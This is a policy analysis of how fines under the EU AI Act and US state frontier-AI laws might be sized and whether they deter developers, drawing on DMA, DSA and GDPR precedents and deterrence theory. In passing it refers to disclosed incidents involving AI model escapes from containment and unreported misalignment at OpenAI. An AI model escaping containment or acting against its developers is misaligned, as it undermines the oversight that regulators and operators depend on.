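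Article 101 caps the fine for a model developer with a turnover of €40 billion at 3%, or €1.2 billion. Past cases suggest a fine far below that. The Commission's search fine on Google was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). That is 1.3% of the DMA's cap. The DSA fines on Temu and AliExpress were each about 0.4% of their parent companies' turnover, or roughly 7% of the DSA's cap.

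| Past fine used as a guide | Same share of turnover | Same share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Google search (DMA) | €52 million | €16 million |
| Temu (DSA) | €160 million | €80 million |

The share of turnover is probably the better guide. The DMA has the higher cap but produced smaller fines relative to turnover, so the cap does not seem to determine the amount. In the X decision, the Commission started from the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches and used the cap only as a ceiling. The AI Act's lower cap is still a reason to set the estimate somewhat below the middle of the first column. A reasonable central estimate is €80 million, or 0.2% of turnover, with a range of €15 million to €200 million.

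A fine for misleading officials need not be smaller. Facebook's €110 million fine over the WhatsApp takeover was about 0.4% of its turnover, and the Commission cited that case in the X decision when explaining how it judges seriousness.

The size of a fine could depend more on whose turnover is counted than on any of these percentages. In X's case, the Commission relied on a definition in the DSA to count the turnover of all the businesses that Elon Musk controls. The AI Act has no such definition, so a developer with a rich owner could contest the same approach.

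National fines will be much smaller. Half of the recorded first GDPR fines were €20,000 or less, and a first AI Act fine on a small business is likely to be between €1,000 and €50,000. The first state penalty on a frontier developer will probably be between $100,000 and $1 million, because the maximum for a first violation is low compared with the developer's income.

### Fining companies that report themselves

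The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic began with incidents the companies disclosed. If disclosure leads to a fine, other developers may disclose less.

Suppose a developer expects the fine for an incident to be €100 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 10% chance of being caught, so hiding it costs €10 million on average. If it discloses the incident and has a 50% chance of being fined, disclosure costs €50 million on average. The Commission could make disclosure cheaper than hiding the incident by cutting the fine for disclosed incidents by more than 80%, or by raising the fine for hidden ones above €500 million. A fine that large would be legal for a company with a €40 billion turnover but far larger than past fines, so a large discount is more realistic.

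Companies in other fields can already get smaller fines by reporting themselves. Under EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to report it with enough evidence can escape the fine entirely, and later ones can get a reduction of up to half. This works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer may have no partner who could report it first, though employees, outside researchers or the victim of a break-in could expose its violation.

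American aviation may be a closer model. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. German law bars data protection authorities from using a company's breach notification to fine it unless the company agrees. Knuddels was fined after reporting its breach, but the fine was low because it cooperated.

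Article 99 of the AI Act requires national authorities, when setting a fine, to consider whether the company reported its own breach. Article 101, which covers fines on model developers, does not require this, though the Commission could still treat disclosure as a reason for leniency.

The Irish case against Twitter suggests another solution, which is to punish the late report rather than the breach. The Commission could fine OpenAI over the missing RubyGems report and be lenient about the Hugging Face incident, which the company did report. OpenAI would object that there is still no clear standard for reporting misalignment, as it said in a post quoted by Euronews (2026). That objection is reasonable for an unusual case such as the wiki, and the AI Office could address it by publishing clearer rules before fining anyone for a borderline omission.

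Full immunity would let a developer neglect containment and file a report after every escape. A discount should therefore depend on fixing the cause and shrink with each repetition.

### Probabilities by target and ground

The percentages below are this report's estimates as of 6 December 2026. Those in each group are conditional on the fine in question happening by the end of 2030, and they add up to 100%.

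| If this happens | Most likely first target or ground | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission fines a model developer: target** | OpenAI, alone or together with another company | 42% |
| | Anthropic, without OpenAI | 13% |
| | Google | 8% |
| | Meta | 7% |
| | Another developer | 30% |
| **Commission fines a model developer: main ground** | Poor risk assessment, risk reduction or security | 38% |
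| | Missing training summary, copyright policy or other documents | 25% |
| | Late or missing incident report | 22% |
| | Bad answer to officials, denied access or a measure not carried out | 15% |
| **National authority fines anyone** | Publisher of an unlabelled deepfake or other AI content | 30% |
| | User or seller of a system under the original bans, such as emotion recognition at work | 25% |
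| | Maker or user of a nudification tool | 20% |
| | Provider that does not mark output or say that a chatbot is an AI | 15% |
| | Other, including high-risk duties | 10% |
| **Developer pays under a state frontier law** | Missing registration, framework or other publication | 35% |
| | Late or missing incident report | 25% |
| | Breaking its own safety framework | 25% |
| | False statement about risk | 15% |

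Poor risk management is the most likely single ground for a Commission fine, because the Act mainly requires the companies under most scrutiny to manage risk, and two of the three DSA fines concerned risk management. But the other grounds combined are more likely, at 62%, because they are easier to prove and most do not depend on whether the Act covers testing.

National authorities will probably act before the Commission. The first fine anywhere under the AI Act has about an 80% chance of going to someone other than a developer of the most powerful models.

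## Whether penalties deter before anyone has been fined

The Commission may not fine a model developer until 2029, but the prospect of a fine can change what developers do before then. Evidence from the GDPR and the AI Act's first year suggests this happens mainly where compliance is cheap and breaches are easy to see.

### What a company weighs

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In this model, a person breaks the law if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money another way. In the simplest version, a company complies if complying costs less than the fine multiplied by the probability of being fined.

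Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion would spend €50 million to comply with the AI Act, which caps its fine at €1.2 billion. If the company expects a fine at the cap, complying is cheaper once the chance of being fined exceeds about 4% (50 divided by 1,200). If it expects a fine of €80 million, an estimate based on past cases, the chance has to exceed 62.5%.

A fined company usually still has to comply afterwards, so it pays the €50 million compliance cost on top of the fine. This lowers the probability of a fine needed to deter a breach.

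| Fine the company expects | Probability needed if it pays only the fine | Probability needed if it must also comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| €1.2 billion | 4% | 4% |
| €200 million | 25% | 20% |
| €80 million | 63% | 38% |
| €15 million | no probability is high enough | 77% |

The earlier estimates imply about a 29% chance (70% multiplied by 42%) that OpenAI will be among the first developers fined by the end of 2030. That makes compliance worthwhile if OpenAI expects the fine to be €200 million, but not if it expects €80 million.

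For a typical company among the 30 or so that received requests for information, the chance of a fine is closer to 9%, assuming that five of them face proceedings and 54% of those cases end in a fine within 858 days. Such a company would spend €50 million on compliance solely to avoid a fine only if it expected the fine to exceed €500 million.

Clear rules deter better than vague ones with the same penalty, because a developer that complies with a vague rule may still be fined. If a careful developer has a 10% chance of a fine and a careless one has a 30% chance, spending the €50 million on compliance reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points. With an expected fine of €80 million, that reduction is worth €16 million.

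### Likelihood, speed and size

Research on ordinary crime has mostly found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows this to the likelihood of getting caught. He cites a study of Richmond, Virginia, where the threat of longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. But in a randomised trial, the threat of a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.

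Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of a penalty as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. People respond to the likelihood they perceive, which may be far from the true one. Before the first fine, companies have little to judge it by except what officials do and say.

These findings may not carry over to large companies. Becker showed that the likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size only to offenders who like taking risks. A company that cares only about its average result would be indifferent between a 10% chance of losing €100 million and a 5% chance of losing €200 million.

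But Nagin offers a reason why likelihood could matter more to companies too. Someone who is arrested can lose friends and a job whatever the sentence. Similarly, a developer in formal proceedings has to pay lawyers and may lose customers even if the case ends without a fine. Opening proceedings may therefore deter other developers well before any decision.

The criminologists Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a hypothesis that the severity of punishment deters only when punishment is likely enough to be a credible threat. If that is true of companies, raising the AI Act's cap on fines would achieve little as long as developers thought a fine unlikely.

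Delay also makes a fine cheaper. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, paying €80 million in three years is equivalent to paying about €60 million today.

### A reputation for fighting

Becker's model treats the probability of a fine as given, but a regulator can influence what companies believe about it. Economists first studied this problem using the example of a chain store that faces a series of challengers, each deciding in turn whether to open a rival shop. If one does, the store either accepts the competition or starts a price war that hurts both sides.

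Reinhard Selten described a paradox in which a chain store faces a fixed series of challengers and could fight early ones to deter the rest. The store has no reason to fight the last challenger, because no others remain to deter. The last challenger knows this, so fighting the second-last would not deter it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, so a fully rational store never fights anyone.

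Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about whether the store enjoys fighting changes the result. In one of their examples, challengers think there is a 10% chance that it does, and each would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose from a price war. With 30 challengers, the first 27 would stay out because they know that even a store that dislikes fighting would fight early on to protect its reputation.

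If the AI Office is the store and companies tempted to ignore a duty are the challengers, the model shows how a threat can work for years without a fine, and why an early case can be worth more than the fine it brings in. In the model, a store that gives way even once loses its reputation completely, and every later challenger enters. Kreps and Wilson call this assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and one lapse probably wouldn't destroy the AI Office's reputation among real companies.

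*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) found that the longer someone can use a reputation, the more it is worth and the larger the early losses it justifies. The AI Office will deal with the same few dozen companies for many years, so it has a strong reason to put resources into an early case, though a commissioner whose term ends in 2029 has a weaker reason.

Real regulators do seem to benefit from reputation. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American fines for water pollution and estimated that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant, so most of the benefit came from plants that had not been fined.

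Losing a case can weaken deterrence, depending on why the regulator lost. A ruling that the AI Act does not cover testing would protect every developer from fines over testing. But if the court annulled a fine because officials had withheld a document, the Commission could avoid that mistake in the next case, so developers would have little reason to relax.

### Websites around the GDPR deadline

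The GDPR let researchers see what companies do when large fines are possible but none has been issued. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) counted the outside technology vendors that websites used, for example to sell advertising or measure visits. These vendors receive data about visitors, so dropping some is one way to comply.

Johnson and colleagues took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. They scanned 27,303 different sites up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. They compared each site's later scans with its scan from just before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May.

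A week after the deadline, the average number of vendors had fallen by 14.9%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three-quarters of that fall came within days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its starting level. Advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most, fell by 24% at first and were still 6% below their starting level at the end of the year.

No regulator fined anyone over such website practices until December 2020, so the initial fall suggests that the prospect of enforcement changed behaviour. We would expect the rebound if website operators had concluded that enforcement was not coming.

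The study had no control group, because the GDPR also influenced sites outside the EU, and only one scan from before the deadline. Vendor use was already growing by about 6% a year, but at that rate, growth would account for only about a fifth of the rebound.

Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risked a large penalty for a small gain. If they are right, the size of a penalty does matter to companies.

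A larger study, *European privacy law and global markets for data* by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. It also found an initial fall in websites' connections to technology vendors after the GDPR took effect, even among websites aimed at audiences outside the EU.

### Training summaries under the AI Act

The AI Act created a similar test. Developers had to publish summaries of their training data from August 2025, but until August 2026 the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so.

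OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish summaries of training content began. In December 2025 the campaign group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that none of OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published a meaningful summary for its new models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without fines.

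More summaries appeared as the year went on. In *EU AI Act training transparency*, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after fines became possible, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, including at least one each from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

The timing fits Becker's model well, though developers also had more time to learn the official template, and researchers got better at finding the documents.

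Some summaries still appeared to be missing after the fining power began. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The summaries make up 63% of the combined total, compared with 66% in August. Both shares are rough because some summaries counted as missing may exist, and some published ones may not yet be compulsory.

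The summaries are also poor. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had identified the specific websites it had collected data from, although the template asks for this. In the later count, most summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, while the best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias. An uninformative summary is harder to detect than a missing one, because recognizing it takes expertise.

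Model cards, the pages where developers describe their models on Hugging Face, provide similar evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act about a month after fines became possible. Of these, 1,128 had statements, most of them short, about who was responsible for compliance rather than how anyone had achieved it. The study covers a single date and only English text, so it can't show whether the threat of fines had changed anything.

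### After a fine

Cookie banners show how behaviour can change once a regulator acts. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 European websites from 2018 to 2024. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a button to reject tracking rose from 3% to 31%.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google and Facebook at the turn of 2022 because their sites made rejecting cookies harder than accepting them. Dimova and colleagues found that the number of compliant French sites in their study had risen by 16% by March 2022, and it rose by a further 22% by September. They found no comparable rise after the CNIL published its recommendations in January 2020, or after its grace period for following them ended in March 2021.

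This is good evidence that a fine can do what guidance alone did not, but only 81 French sites had a banner throughout, so the first jump may reflect about a dozen sites. Google also announced a new banner in April 2022, which other sites may have copied. One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL.

Johnson and colleagues record that the CNIL had already fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies in December 2020. Yet the French data show no similar jump in early 2021. The later fines concerned the missing reject button, which suggests that companies mostly correct the breach for which another company has just been fined. A first AI Act fine for a misleading answer might therefore lead companies to answer officials more accurately without improving their risk assessments.

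### Keeping the threat credible

A regulator that has not yet fined anyone can still make companies think they are likely to get caught. Requests for information are the easiest way to do this. The best evidence that they work comes from the campaign group noyb, which sent complaints to 500 websites in May 2021. According to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of the sites had fixed their faults by August, without a fine. California's attorney general had a similar experience with notices sent under the state's privacy law.

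Both cases involved faults that a website owner could correct in an afternoon. Letters will probably be less effective where compliance is expensive, such as when a company must retrain a model or delay its release.

Companies can fear interim measures more than a fine. A developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose €80 million in sales in less than four days if an order kept all its models off the EU market. An order against a single model would cost it less. TikTok withdrew the disputed feature of TikTok Lite within two days of the Commission announcing that it intended to impose interim measures.

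Italy has used this approach with AI companies. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, its data protection authority suspended access to ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika before it fined the companies behind them. The authority also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the suspension, long before it was fined. A court later annulled that fine.

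The evidence on published priorities is mixed. Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that reject buttons correlated more closely with official guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). But countries that care about privacy may have more of all three, and in France guidance alone was not enough. Publishing priorities probably works best when companies know that inspections will follow, as they did under the SEC's marketing rule.

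Binding commitments help officials police the company that makes them, because they can compare its conduct with a specific promise. But they may encourage other companies to delay complying. A company that expects to settle without a fine can ignore a duty until officials contact it, then spend the €50 million it would have had to spend anyway. In Becker's model, that company should comply early only if it is certain to get caught.

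Waiting to comply is riskier when regulators can later fine companies for earlier conduct. Slaughter and May report that Finland's data protection authority fined a pharmacy chain €1.1 million over data it had shared with Google and Meta between 2018 and 2022. The AI Act's five-year limitation period would allow similar delays. Late fines stop companies from assuming that an old breach is safe, but Tyler's ranking suggests they deter less than quick ones.

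Whistleblowers can reveal breaches that officials would never find on their own. The AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, as 高 describes. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to hide an incident that could bring a €100 million fine, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% would triple the expected cost of hiding it. There are no known figures on how many people have used the channel. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and received two in two years.

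Private lawsuits can cost more than any likely fine. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, more than the €1.2 billion cap in the example above. But the threat of a lawsuit can make companies less willing to obey a disclosure rule. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the training summaries mentioned the data sources involved in current lawsuits. A developer may well prefer a modest fine for a vague summary to giving copyright owners evidence against it.

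### What makes the threat less credible

Postponing a duty puts the companies that prepared for it at a disadvantage. Suppose two recruitment firms expected the EU's high-risk rules to start in August 2026. One spent €2 million on compliance and the other waited. When the EU moved the start to December 2027, the firm that waited kept its money for another 16 months. Both firms have less reason to prepare early next time.

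A grace period weakens deterrence less if it has a firm end date. Websites made most of their changes within days of the GDPR deadline, so a date that companies believe in can get them to comply even if they ignore the law until then. South Korea's promise of "at least" a year without fines gives companies no such date.

Thin staffing lowers the actual probability of a fine, and developers' lawyers can easily work out how few cases the AI Office's small evaluation unit can handle. The office can partly make up for this by keeping its choice of targets unpredictable. All 30 companies have some reason to comply if each thinks it could be among the five that face proceedings, but the others have less reason to if they know that OpenAI and Anthropic come first.

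American trade threats probably make some developers think a fine is less likely, but they also give the Commission a chance to prove its determination. In the reputation models, fighting is most convincing when it clearly hurts the fighter. The Commission's fine on Google in July 2026, while Washington was preparing new tariffs, was therefore a stronger signal to OpenAI than its fine on Temu two months earlier.

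Annulled fines reduce what a company expects to pay. If developers think that half of all fines will fail in court, a fine of €80 million deters them only as much as a certain fine of €40 million. A company with little to lose in Europe may not respond even to fines that stand. According to Slaughter and May, European and British authorities had fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total by mid-2025, and the first of those fines had not prevented the later ones.

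### Why rare penalties can still work

*Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and the loss of a licence at the top. Most cases end near the base because companies know the regulator can escalate to harsher penalties. On this view, a severe penalty makes persuasion more effective even if officials rarely use it, so it would be a mistake to judge a regulator by how often it fines companies.

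*Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a review drawing on research into pollution, tax and safety rules, concluded that inspections and penalties deter companies but do not fully explain why they comply. Some companies obey because they think they should or because they value their reputation, and treating them as suspects from the start could make them less open. The AI Office depends on developers to explain systems that few outsiders understand, so it would lose a lot of information if they became defensive.

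But the pyramid works only if companies believe that officials will escalate. Companies can judge this from past cases under an established law, but nobody has yet seen the AI Office go beyond a request for information under the AI Act.

A lack of fines is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean either that persuasion is working or that companies are ignoring the law without consequence. If most of the 46 missing training summaries appear after letters from the AI Office, persuasion is working. If a developer ignores repeated letters and still faces no proceedings, other developers will have good reason to doubt that they will ever be fined.
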